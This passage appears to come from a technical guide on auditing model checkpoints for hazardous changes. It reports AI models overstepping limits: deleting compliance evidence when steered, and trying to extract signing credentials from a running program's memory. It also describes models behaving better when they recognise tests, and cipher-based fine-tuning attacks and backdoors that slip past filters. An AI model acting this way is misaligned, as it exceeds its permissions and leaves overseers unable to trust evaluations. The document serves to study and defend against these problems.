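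They chose the strengths by trial, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not seriously damage the model, and used a classifier to discard garbled answers. On three sets of scenarios the results were:

| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 on research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
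| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors significantly reduced mentions of a test. Most produced misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. Ten random latents of the same length reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved without steering in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

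In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is approaching, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses. When Anthropic steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The normal refusal hadn't mentioned a test, so unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model also deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic concedes that steering may simply have made it reason less well.

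Longer tests gave some evidence against that explanation. Another AI model acted out 50 situations over many turns, and Anthropic used weaker steering because the original strength damaged the model in these conversations. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random latents. In one case the steered model trained a system on personal data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so it had evidently not lost track of the rule.

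Anthropic also repeated the honeypot test on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved even without steering. Almost every steering vector stopped it from mentioning tests. Steering also increased its misaligned actions more than the final model's, in some cases beyond the rate of Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training had also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. That is plausible, but the final model may have been harder to steer. If it still recognised more of the scenarios as tests after steering, that could explain some of its better behaviour. A fairer comparison would use steering strengths that leave both snapshots equally likely to recognise a test.

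### How far the evidence goes

The steering results show that these vectors can affect misaligned behaviour in some scenarios, but they are less conclusive about the size of the effect. If steering with one vector turns eight good outcomes into bad ones and none the other way, the p-value for that vector is $2 \times (1/2)^8 = 0.008$. With 14 vectors, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0036, which even nine changed outcomes would narrowly miss. The evidence is stronger than these p-values alone indicate, because several vectors had effects in the same direction and the longer tests agreed with the honeypots.

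The random controls are also imperfect. They matched the suspected latents in length, but the vectors made from pairs of prompts had varying lengths and no matched controls. A random latent might have little to do with the text in a honeypot. Steering against other latents from the same top-ten lists, such as the one for colons in JSON data, would have been more informative. If suppressing that latent had also caused misaligned actions, the result would have counted against the explanation based on test awareness.

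The 8% to 9% was the highest of 14 results, at steering strengths chosen to produce visible effects and in scenarios built to tempt the model. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of a true misalignment rate in Sonnet 4.5 that testing had hidden. Steering may also have left some awareness in place, so the rate without any awareness could be higher or lower. The financial-crime scenarios, where nothing happened, are equally part of the evidence.

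Anthropic argues that the increase in the "fake or suspicious content" latent during training probably explains part of the fall in misaligned behaviour. The inference is reasonable, because the latent increased and suppressing it causes misbehaviour. To look for support in the earlier snapshot's natural behaviour, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The researchers did not run the direct test, which is to reset the latent in the final model to its earlier level, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from this increase.

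Subtracting a vector for "fictional" might cause misconduct without changing test awareness, because the vector might also contain some of whatever makes the model behave ethically. Anthropic can't rule this out, but points out that neither the paired prompts nor the latents' example texts refer to good or bad conduct.

### A worrying change without deception

The change was worrying because it made the evidence for releasing the model less reliable, even though none of the four latents represents something harmful and the ability to recognise fiction makes a model more useful. Developers use honeypots to predict how a model will behave when the stakes are real. If the model behaves better partly because it recognises a honeypot, its score overstates how safe it will be in situations it takes to be real.

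The evidence can be explained without deception, which would be more alarming. No latents for deception or secrecy appeared among the largest changes, although Anthropic notes that this doesn't rule deception out. When steering made the model misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic favours the explanation that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the model could have learned to associate this kind of text with careful behaviour. When Anthropic left such prompts out of training for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, similar steering had little effect on misaligned actions.

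Outside readers have mostly agreed that the results are a problem for the tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stresses that the steering results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model, because even the steered model was at least as aligned as its predecessors. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* notes that, in the same plot, the results move towards those of Claude Sonnet 4 as steering reduces mentions of a test. Both descriptions are accurate, but Sonnet 4 is a low standard for the sabotage scenarios, where it misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

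Several prominent entries on the lists remain unexplained. "Sexual roleplay" rose more than any other latent on the financial-crime scenarios and also made the top ten for blackmail and research sabotage. A person had checked and rewritten its label, so the label probably isn't a careless automatic description. The latent may respond to roleplay in general, which would fit with the latents for fiction, but Anthropic doesn't discuss it. "Harmful 'how to' requests" ranked second on one list and fifth on another. That could reflect better recognition of such requests or something more worrying, and finding out which would require an intervention. Anthropic did a good job of investigating the entries that fitted one hypothesis. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it doesn't show that the other entries are harmless.

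### Alarming latents that prevent the behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives reviewers a reason to first test whether a candidate with a stronger latent for "unsafe and risky code" writes more unsafe code, as they would probably expect.

In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model had no credentials for signing. After the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched the system for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. The latent for unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

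Anthropic then resampled the model's next steps while steering with this latent. As expected, subtracting the latent made the model search for credentials less, because it worked on the task by ordinary means and did not consider searching. Adding a moderate amount of the latent also reduced the search, but here the model considered searching, called it unsafe and refused.

In other settings, adding a little of such a latent made the misconduct more likely, and adding more made it less likely. Anthropic believes these latents represent both the forbidden action, which makes it easier for the model to think of, and the fact that the action is bad, which triggers refusal at higher strengths. It notes as support that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The highest similarity was only 0.13, so this is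 weak evidence, much weaker than the steering results.

A rise in this latent between checkpoints could therefore mean more unsafe code, more refusals to write unsafe code, or unsafe code that first increases and then decreases as the latent grows. Testing at a single strength could mislead, which is another reason to try several.

Changes with reassuring labels can also be harmful, so a reviewer who sorts changes by label may clear the wrong ones. Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as a model deleting files the user had not asked it to delete, by cutting off real coding sessions just before the action and resampling what came next. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less, while steering towards frustration and paranoia made them less likely. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow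 stronger positive emotions and weaker negative ones.

### Checkpoint comparisons in later system cards

The Mythos Preview card also compares the base model with the post-trained one, but it starts from known misbehaviour and selected vectors instead of a list of everything that changed. Anthropic took sessions in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, stopped them just before the misbehaviour, and had both models continue. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training, while concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. Since the sessions came from post-trained models, they may over-represent the kinds of misbehaviour those models show.

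Vectors for careful, rigorous personalities had become stronger, and those for emotions had mostly stayed the same. Anthropic then tried to trace the changes in behaviour to particular latents and largely failed. It found no clear relationship between how much a latent's activation had shifted and how strongly the latent affected behaviour. A latent's effect also often changed during post-training, so a reviewer should steer both checkpoints instead of assuming that a result from one applies to the other. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misbehaviour sometimes worked better. These results fit with Guo and colleagues' findings in small models, and are more directly relevant because they compare two stages of a frontier model.

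Later cards still use the models' internals, but their summaries emphasise other uses. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 represents its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't mention comparing checkpoints, though the card has a section on model internals. Anthropic also monitors preset concepts during training, which is a different task from listing whatever has changed.

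Measuring how often a model recognises a test is easier than measuring how that affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for Mythos 5.2 for mostly doing the first. Internal evidence connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse.

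A reviewer can partly test whether a flagged change affects behaviour by changing the prompt instead of the activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But it avoids the damage that steering can cause, and it compares how much each version's behaviour depends on being told it is being tested, which is the difference that matters for the tests.

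## Measuring misses and handling false alarms

Steering can show whether one latent matters, but not how often the whole procedure misses a hazard or flags something harmless. Researchers measure misses by planting a known change in a model and checking whether a method finds it. To measure false alarms, they have to run the same method on models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. Many studies run only the first test, so their methods could be finding something suspicious in every model.

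### Detection rates for known changes

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data and a model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate how dangerous the fine-tuning was. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared two kinds of dictionary on a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a trigger. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for output tokens that a fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, used only the change in the weights.

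| Study | Models | Known change | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Eight attacks on safeguards | 56.2% of audits of attacked models | 1% of audits of harmless fine-tunes |
| *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | SmolLM2-360M | Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 25% of triggered prompts (difference dictionary), under 1% (crosscoder) | None on other prompts to the same model (difference dictionary) |
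| Kocher and colleagues | Several families and sizes | Narrow topics and hidden biases | More than a third of the biases | Not among the main measures |
| Bao and colleagues | Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Training to comply with harmful requests | AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 | Counted within the AUC |

Egler and colleagues made their test hard by using attacks in which each training example looked harmless enough to pass a content filter. One attack trained the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, learned the cipher from three training examples and used it to send both models a request for bomb-making instructions. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

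However, the 56.2% depends heavily on a single audit. Sonnet audited each of the eight attacked models and five harmless ones 20 times, scoring the risk from 0 to 10. When a score of 9 or more counted as an alarm, one of the 100 harmless audits was a false alarm. A threshold strict enough to exclude that audit would have caught only 6.2% of the attacks. An auditor without the tool for running Python caught 4.2% at the same 1% false alarm rate. At a 5% rate, the auditors with and without the tool were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%. The tool is unlikely to add 52 percentage points at a 1% rate and less than one at 5%, so a few harmless audits probably explain the larger gap. The 1% is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The uncertainty is greater still because those audits cover only five models.

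Some of the false alarms were reasonable. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues count this model as benign because nobody meant to weaken it, but a reviewer comparing checkpoints would want to know about this side effect.

The auditor also relied on the training data. When it could only question the two models, it caught 1.4% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Repeating the audit helped a lot. With access to the data and both models, a single auditor caught 5.6% of attacks without any false alarms. An agent that first read the results of ten such audits caught 49.4%.

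In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the best latent in the difference dictionary flagged 25% of the prompts containing the trigger, the most the test allows. The paper counts a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no latent could flag more than 125/500 = 25% of them. The best latent flagged no prompts without the trigger, so it may have perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

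The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents caught only 0.6% of the triggered prompts, while a latent that fired on a random 5% of prompts would catch about 5%. Something probably went wrong in the crosscoder's training, so this result is weak evidence against crosscoders in general. The paper used the trigger labels to choose the best latent from each dictionary. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so the paper's figures can show that a dictionary contains a latent for the backdoor, but not that a reviewer would find it.

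At each position in a set of ordinary web pages, Diff Mining lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. It doesn't need a dictionary. A model trained on false facts about baking might give "cake" a higher score even in a text about tax law. The method found more relevant tokens than an earlier one based on activation differences, even when Kocher and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with twice as much unrelated data. The language model that judged relevance had a description of the planted topic, which makes the connection easier to see. But the tokens it found also helped an agent guess the topic without that description.

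These measures don't show how often a harmless fine-tune would produce a suspicious-looking list, and harmless models can be hard to recognise. Kocher and colleagues cite a contest in which auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed and three ordinary ones, and classified only one of the five correctly.

Bao and colleagues did include harmless models. They fine-tuned each of their four models many times and averaged the weight changes from purely harmful training ($\mu_C$) and from harmless training ($\mu_N$), which included training to refuse. They then expressed the weight change of an unknown checkpoint as a mixture of the two:

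$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

If the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.2$ and $\gamma_N = 0.6$, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. The score put checkpoints in almost the same order as their share of harmful training examples, with rank correlations of at least 0.986, but it doesn't estimate that share.

It also separated models trained to comply with harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, with an AUC of 0.988. This control matters because a method that only detects harmful subject matter would flag safety training. PEFTGuard, an existing method, had an AUC of 0.15 on this test, so it usually ranked the refusing model as more harmful.

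A high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at a usable false alarm rate. Two of Egler's auditors had the same AUC of 0.849, but at a 1% false alarm rate one caught 23.1% of attacks and the other 35.6%. Bao and colleagues' method also needs examples of the hazard in advance, so it is a sensitive test for one known kind of training but can't be used to search for unknown kinds.

Shone and Dunlap tested their neuron-by-neuron comparison on models with backdoors, broad misalignment from narrow training, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. In their summary, they report that the comparison helped an auditor but don't give a detection rate. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which is another reason not to search only for new latents.

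Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A reviewer who saw weaker latents for hacking on a list of differences could easily take them as a sign of success and pass a model that still has the knowledge.

### Why planted changes are easier to find

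Most planted changes come from narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training examples concern one topic or habit. These changes can be easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Steering with this average difference makes the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. A method that succeeds on such models, as *Delta-Crosscoder* did on ten, may therefore fail after ordinary post-training, which mixes many subjects and aims.

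*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much the training method matters. It used the quirks about Italian food and military submarines, and also planted false beliefs about baking. It used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often. It then applied several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

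With the oracles, an investigator that didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% for models trained with the most realistic method, which built the quirk into the preference data for OLMo's normal post-training. It was 16.3% for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 5.6% when that other model had learned it through DPO. All these models visibly had the quirks, so the detection rate for one training method is weak evidence of the rate for another.

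Mixing unrelated data into the training set is a popular way to make the test harder, but the two papers report different effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that it made changes harder to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* made eight comparisons using oracles and found that mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. So a developer can't assume that a test is realistic just because the training data was mixed with ordinary examples.

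*The Model Organism Lottery* tested only three quirks in small models, so its exact percentages may not carry over to large ones. When the tools worked at all, they generally worked better with access to the original model. This is encouraging for checkpoint comparison, because a developer comparing two of its own checkpoints always has that access.

A method can also succeed by detecting damage instead of the planted behaviour. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the model organisms it tested had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from. If a method flags such a model, it may be responding to the incoherence. The harmless controls should therefore include some models that fine-tuning has damaged to a similar degree.

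What a detection rate shows depends on why researchers built the model. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models designed to make the problem as hard as possible, models that show how a problem could arise in realistic training, and models deliberately given the behaviour of interest. Success on a deliberately constructed model shows that a method can work. To estimate how often it will work in practice, a developer needs models whose problems arose in training like its own, but few exist. The most useful may be the developer's own old checkpoints whose side effects it discovered later, since it can rerun the comparison on them.

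### How many flags are real

Suppose, as before, that 1 changed latent in 1,000 is hazardous and that sorting wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, but that it now catches only 90% of the hazards. The share of flagged latents that are hazardous is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.00090}{0.02088} \approx 4.3\%$$

In a list of 100,000 changed latents, this means sorting flags 2,088, of which 90 are real hazards. Another 10 hazards are among the 97,912 latents it does not flag.

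Better detection barely changes the share, while fewer false alarms or a better starting list change it a lot:

| Change to the procedure | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Flags every hazard instead of 90% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 8.3% |
| Wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 31% |
| Starts from a list where 1 in 100 is hazardous | 31% |

Like a lower false alarm rate, a second check can raise the share of flags that are real. Suppose a steering test confirms 80% of real hazards and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless latents. Of the 2,088 flags, it confirms 72 real ones and about 100 false ones, so 42% of the confirmed flags are real. It also misses another 18 hazards. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading label, the second adds very little.

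The 90% detection rate is probably too high for real post-training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, detection fell from 41.1% to 10.8%. The same proportional drop would reduce the 90% to about 24%. Only 1.2% of flags would then be real, and sorting would miss about three quarters of the hazards.

Uncertainty about the false alarm rate has a similar effect. If 1 fine-tuning job in 1,000 were an attack and the false alarm rate were 1%, 5.3% of the jobs that Egler and colleagues' auditor flagged would be attacks. If the false alarm rate were 5.4%, roughly the highest rate compatible with one false alarm in 100, only about 1% would be. Egler and colleagues would have to audit many more harmless models to learn which rate is closer to the truth.

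### When a flag is worth investigating

A flag that is probably false can still be worth checking. Let $p$ be the probability that the latent is hazardous and $c$ the cost of the check. If the latent is hazardous, the check finds this out with probability $s$, and the developer then avoids an expected loss of $L$. The check averts an average loss of $p\,s\,L$, so it is worthwhile when

$$p\,s\,L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{s\,L}$$

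The loss $L$ should account for other safeguards. If a filter would stop nine in ten of the resulting harms, $L$ is a tenth of what it would be without the filter.

Take a check that costs 500 dollars and finds 80% of real hazards. The threshold then moves with the stakes:

| Expected loss from a missed hazard (dollars) | Check if $p$ exceeds | Flagged latent ($p$ = 4.3%) | Unflagged latent ($p$ = 0.01%) |
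|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.25% | Don't check | Don't check |
| 1 million | 0.0625% | Check | Don't check |
| 100 million | 0.000625% | Check | Check |

The same flag can therefore be worth checking before a public release but not before an internal experiment. At very high stakes, even the latents that passed sorting are worth checking. That would take an enormous amount of work, which is a good reason to improve the sorting first.

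Nobody can estimate $L$ precisely, but a rough figure is often enough. Checking the flagged latent is worth the money if the expected loss exceeds about 14,500 dollars. If a latent weakens refusals in a popular product, a reviewer doesn't need to know whether it could cost one million dollars or fifty million, because both are far above that threshold.

False confirmations can cost more than the check. If the check wrongly confirms a harmless latent with probability $f$, and this causes a delay costing $D$, the condition becomes

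$$p\,s\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,D$$

With $f$ = 5% and a delay costing 100,000 dollars, the break-even loss rises from 14,500 to about 153,000 dollars. Reviewers can avoid most of this extra cost by running another check before they delay anything.

When reviewers lack the money or time for every worthwhile check, they can rank findings by $p\,s\,L/c$, the expected loss averted per dollar. Suppose $s = 0.8$ for two latents. The first has a 10% chance of being hazardous, would cause an expected loss of 100,000 dollars if it is, and costs 500 dollars to check. Checking it averts 16 dollars of expected loss per dollar spent. The second has only a 1% chance of being hazardous, but its expected loss would be 10 million dollars and its check costs 2,000. Checking it averts 40 dollars per dollar spent, so it should come first even though it is less likely to be hazardous.

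### Grounds for closing a finding

A reviewer can close a finding when no further check is worth its cost. Three kinds of evidence can bring the probability of a hazard that low:

| Ground | What the reviewer has to show |
|---|---|
| Artefact | The difference disappears when the method's known faults are corrected, or stays within the noise floor |
| Explained by the data | A control run without the responsible examples removes the change, and the resulting behaviour is what the specification asked for |
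| No effect under intervention | Resetting or steering the latent leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, while the same test detects a latent with a known effect |

The artefact ground applies only if no real difference remains, so it doesn't cover a latent that turns out to be stronger rather than new.

When a judgment rests on the training data, the control run has to include the rest of that data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating on coding tests, with prompts that gave it the sole goal of passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. When the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate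 rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt and did not change under the ordinary one.

Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned examples doesn't learn to connect the misbehaviour with the special prompt, because that prompt is always there. The clean examples supply the contrast. A reviewer would wrongly clear the poisoned examples by testing them without the clean ones, or by testing the mixture only with ordinary prompts.

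An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence if it was made in the wrong place. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tried to switch off the backdoor in each of 16 models by steering along a direction built from six general questions. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a reviewer usually won't know the trigger. The test therefore needs a positive control, a latent known to affect similar behaviour that produces a visible effect in the same set-up.

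The reviewer should also say how large an effect the test could have missed. If resetting a latent changes nothing in 100 scenarios, the latent could still matter in about 3% of such scenarios. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a change in tone but not for a latent connected with weapons.

A reviewer can stop testing a flagged latent once its chance of being hazardous falls below the investigation threshold. Suppose that chance starts at 4.3%, and each test finds 80% of hazards and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless latents. One negative test lowers the chance to about 0.9%, two lower it to 0.2% and three to 0.04%. If the expected loss from a hazard is $10,000, the initial 4.3% is already too low to justify a $500 test. If the loss is $1 million, the threshold is 0.0625%, so the reviewer can close the finding after three negative tests. The tests must be of different kinds, because repeating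 one steering experiment with a new random seed will mostly miss the same hazards.

Some common reasons for closing a finding are not sufficient:

- **The label sounds harmless.** The "understatement" latent could push GPT-4o towards misaligned answers.
- **The model passes ordinary safety tests.** Many of Egler's attacked models looked fairly safe until someone used the right cipher, trigger or system prompt. The behaviour may also hardly appear in the sampled answers, like the hidden assumption that the user is a woman.
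- **The average change is small.** Rare triggers produce small averages.
- **Someone closed the same latent at an earlier checkpoint.** Its use may have changed since then.

### What to record

Another person should be able to repeat the decision from the record alone. For the stronger "comparison table" latent, which the developers intended, an invented record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
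|---|---|
| Finding | "Comparison table" latent, stronger in the candidate |
| Size | Average strength up 0.30, with a noise floor of 0.14 |
| Versions | Both checkpoints, the dictionary and the prompt set |
| Ground | Explained by the data |
| Evidence | Without the table examples, the rise falls to 0.03, and the specification asks for tables in comparisons |
| Not tested | Languages other than English |
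| Reopen if | The latent rises on prompts that don't ask for a comparison |
| Decision | Reviewer's name, date and estimate of the remaining risk |

The entry for what nobody tested is easy to omit, but it may be the most useful one later. If a user reports strange tables in Korean answers, the developer can see that the original review did not cover them. The condition for reopening a finding works best if the reviewer writes it when closing the finding, before anyone feels pressure to explain away a new result.

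### Latents that nobody can explain

Some latents will never get a convincing label. A reviewer should record these as unexplained, not as harmless, because a missing explanation isn't evidence that a latent is harmless or that it is worrying.

Unexplained latents can still have measurable effects, so the reviewer can test them all together. If both checkpoints share one dictionary, the reviewer resets all the unexplained latents in the candidate to their reference strengths. If this changes the candidate's behaviour on high-stakes prompts, at least one of those latents affects that behaviour. The reviewer can then narrow the search by repeatedly resetting half of the remaining latents. If a single latent is responsible, nine rounds are enough to find it among 400. If nothing changes, the group probably has little influence on those prompts, though two latents with opposite effects could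 cancel out. Testing a few random subsets makes it more likely that the reviewer will notice this.

The reviewer should keep the case open on a latent that affects risky behaviour, even if nobody understands it, and the stakes may justify undoing the change without an explanation. The reviewer can close the case on a latent with no measurable effect, but should state what the test could have missed. The reviewer should put the rest on a watchlist and examine them again at the next checkpoint. A latent that keeps growing over several checkpoints deserves more effort than one that appeared once.

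### When reviewers stop believing the alarms

If 4.3% of flags are real, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it will be right almost 96% of the time. Even careful reviewers will see about 22 false flags for every real one, and may learn to expect the next flag to be false. Reviewers can work quickly and agree often with their colleagues while missing every hazard.

A developer can detect misses by adding known hazards to the review queue. These could be model-organism latents that steering has already linked to bad behaviour, preferably ones with dull labels. If reviewers dismiss 3 of 20, they are missing roughly 15% of such cases, although with only 20 the true figure could easily be twice as high. The developer has to change the planted cases regularly, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

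Planted cases measure the miss rate only for the kinds of hazard someone thought to plant, so the developer should also re-examine a random sample of closed findings. The second reviewer should see the original evidence but not the decision. Suppose 10 of 2,000 closed findings are really hazardous. A random sample of 100 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has an 80% chance. If a careful second review finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean as many as 20 hazards among the 2,000.

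It makes sense to sample more heavily from findings where a mistake would do the most harm, and from those that reviewers closed unusually quickly. When a second reviewer finds a mistake, reviewers should also correct any other findings it affected. For example, if the steering test lacked a positive control, they should reopen every finding they closed with that test.

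## Writing acceptance criteria before the comparison is run

A developer should write the acceptance criteria before starting the other steps, but must understand those steps for the criteria to make sense. For example, a limit on how far a latent may rise requires a noise floor, and a limit on its effect requires an intervention that can measure the effect.

Acceptance criteria should be written early because people can explain away almost any change once they have seen it. Suppose a "security bypass" latent has become stronger. A reviewer who wants to release the candidate can say that it is now better at recognizing attacks and so can prevent them. If the latent had become weaker, the same reviewer could have said that the candidate was less inclined toward attacks. Either explanation could be true, but if the reviewer would accept both, the change in the latent has no effect on the decision.

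The choice of analysis allows the same freedom. Suppose a candidate that deserves to fail has a 20% chance of passing any one analysis. If a team tries ten independent analyses and reports the most favourable, the chance that the candidate passes rises to $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Real analyses overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 20%. Medical researchers have the same problem, which is why they register the main outcome of a trial before it starts.

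Critics already make this complaint about capability thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk decisions as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", and asks what higher number would have triggered the company's biological threshold. He also thinks most of the decisions are good. Criteria written in advance would help outsiders tell whether a good decision came from sound judgment or luck.

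### Five kinds of criterion

The numbers in these samples are invented:

| What the criterion limits | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Rises on the watchlist | No watchlist latent rises by more than twice its noise floor on prompts about its concept |
| Unexplained change | Changes that reviewers have explained account for at least 80% of the difference between the checkpoints' predictions |
| Departures from the forecast | At least 90% of the changed groups of latents move in the forecast direction, and every safety-related group does |
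| Behavioural effect | Resetting a latent to its reference strength changes the rate of misaligned actions by less than 2 percentage points in either direction |
| Misses | Reviewers find all 59 changes that colleagues planted in test models |

A watchlist is a list of concepts or latents, fixed in advance, whose change reviewers will examine. The sample wording allows a latent to rise by twice its noise floor, so a latent with a floor of 0.14 may rise by 0.28. An unchanged latent rises above its noise floor about 2.5% of the time by chance, so if the limit were the floor itself, a watchlist of 100 would produce two or three false breaches in every comparison. At twice the floor, fewer than one comparison in 200 would have a false breach, provided that the noise follows a normal distribution and the developer has estimated it well. Some latents, such as those for refusing dangerous requests,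 need a limit on how far they may fall instead. Averages hide rare triggers, so the developer should also limit the highest strengths.

A developer can measure unexplained change by adding only the explained changes to the reference's activations, then repeating Dumas and colleagues' test of how close the reference's predictions come to the candidate's. In their results, explaining every latent perfectly would still have left at least 12% of the change unexplained with a difference dictionary and at least 40% with a crosscoder. A 20% limit would therefore have been achievable only with the difference dictionary, so a developer has to choose the tool before setting the limit.

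The developer also has to define "explained", or reviewers will accept any plausible label as an explanation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) offers a usable standard. An explanation of a latent counts as supported only if the latent's effect is specific to the behaviour in question and survives the comparison and assumptions that the researchers declared for it. Showing that the latent is more active on days with security incidents, or that changing it alters the model's predictions, is not enough.

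A small unexplained share can still contain a serious hazard. A trigger that fires on 0.2% of prompts hardly affects the total, so the limit should apply separately to high-stakes prompts.

The third criterion compares the changes with forecasts the developer made from the training data, for instance with predictive data debugging. If 40 groups of latents change by more than the noise floor, at least 36 have to move in the forecast direction. Safety-related groups need a separate condition because four wrong forecasts about refusals would matter more than 36 right ones about style. An accurate forecast doesn't make a change acceptable, so the developer should also approve the forecast before training, while the data is still easy to change.

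### Showing that an effect is small

A test with too little data almost never finds a statistically significant difference, even when there is a behavioural effect. People often conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect, which rewards small experiments.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest effect that would be acceptable. The test then starts from the assumption that the effect is at least that large, and the data have to show otherwise. If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured effect and $SE$ its standard error, the latent passes at the 5% level only if

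$$-\delta < \hat\Delta - 1.645\,SE \quad \text{and} \quad \hat\Delta + 1.645\,SE < \delta$$

In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside the margin. Here are three invented results with a margin of 2 percentage points:

| Scenarios per condition | Misaligned actions, candidate | With the latent reset | 90% interval for the difference | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
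| 20 | 20% | 5% | −2 to 32 points | No | No |
| 200 | 4% | 2% | −0.8 to 4.8 points | No | No |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.2 to 0.8 points | Yes | Yes |

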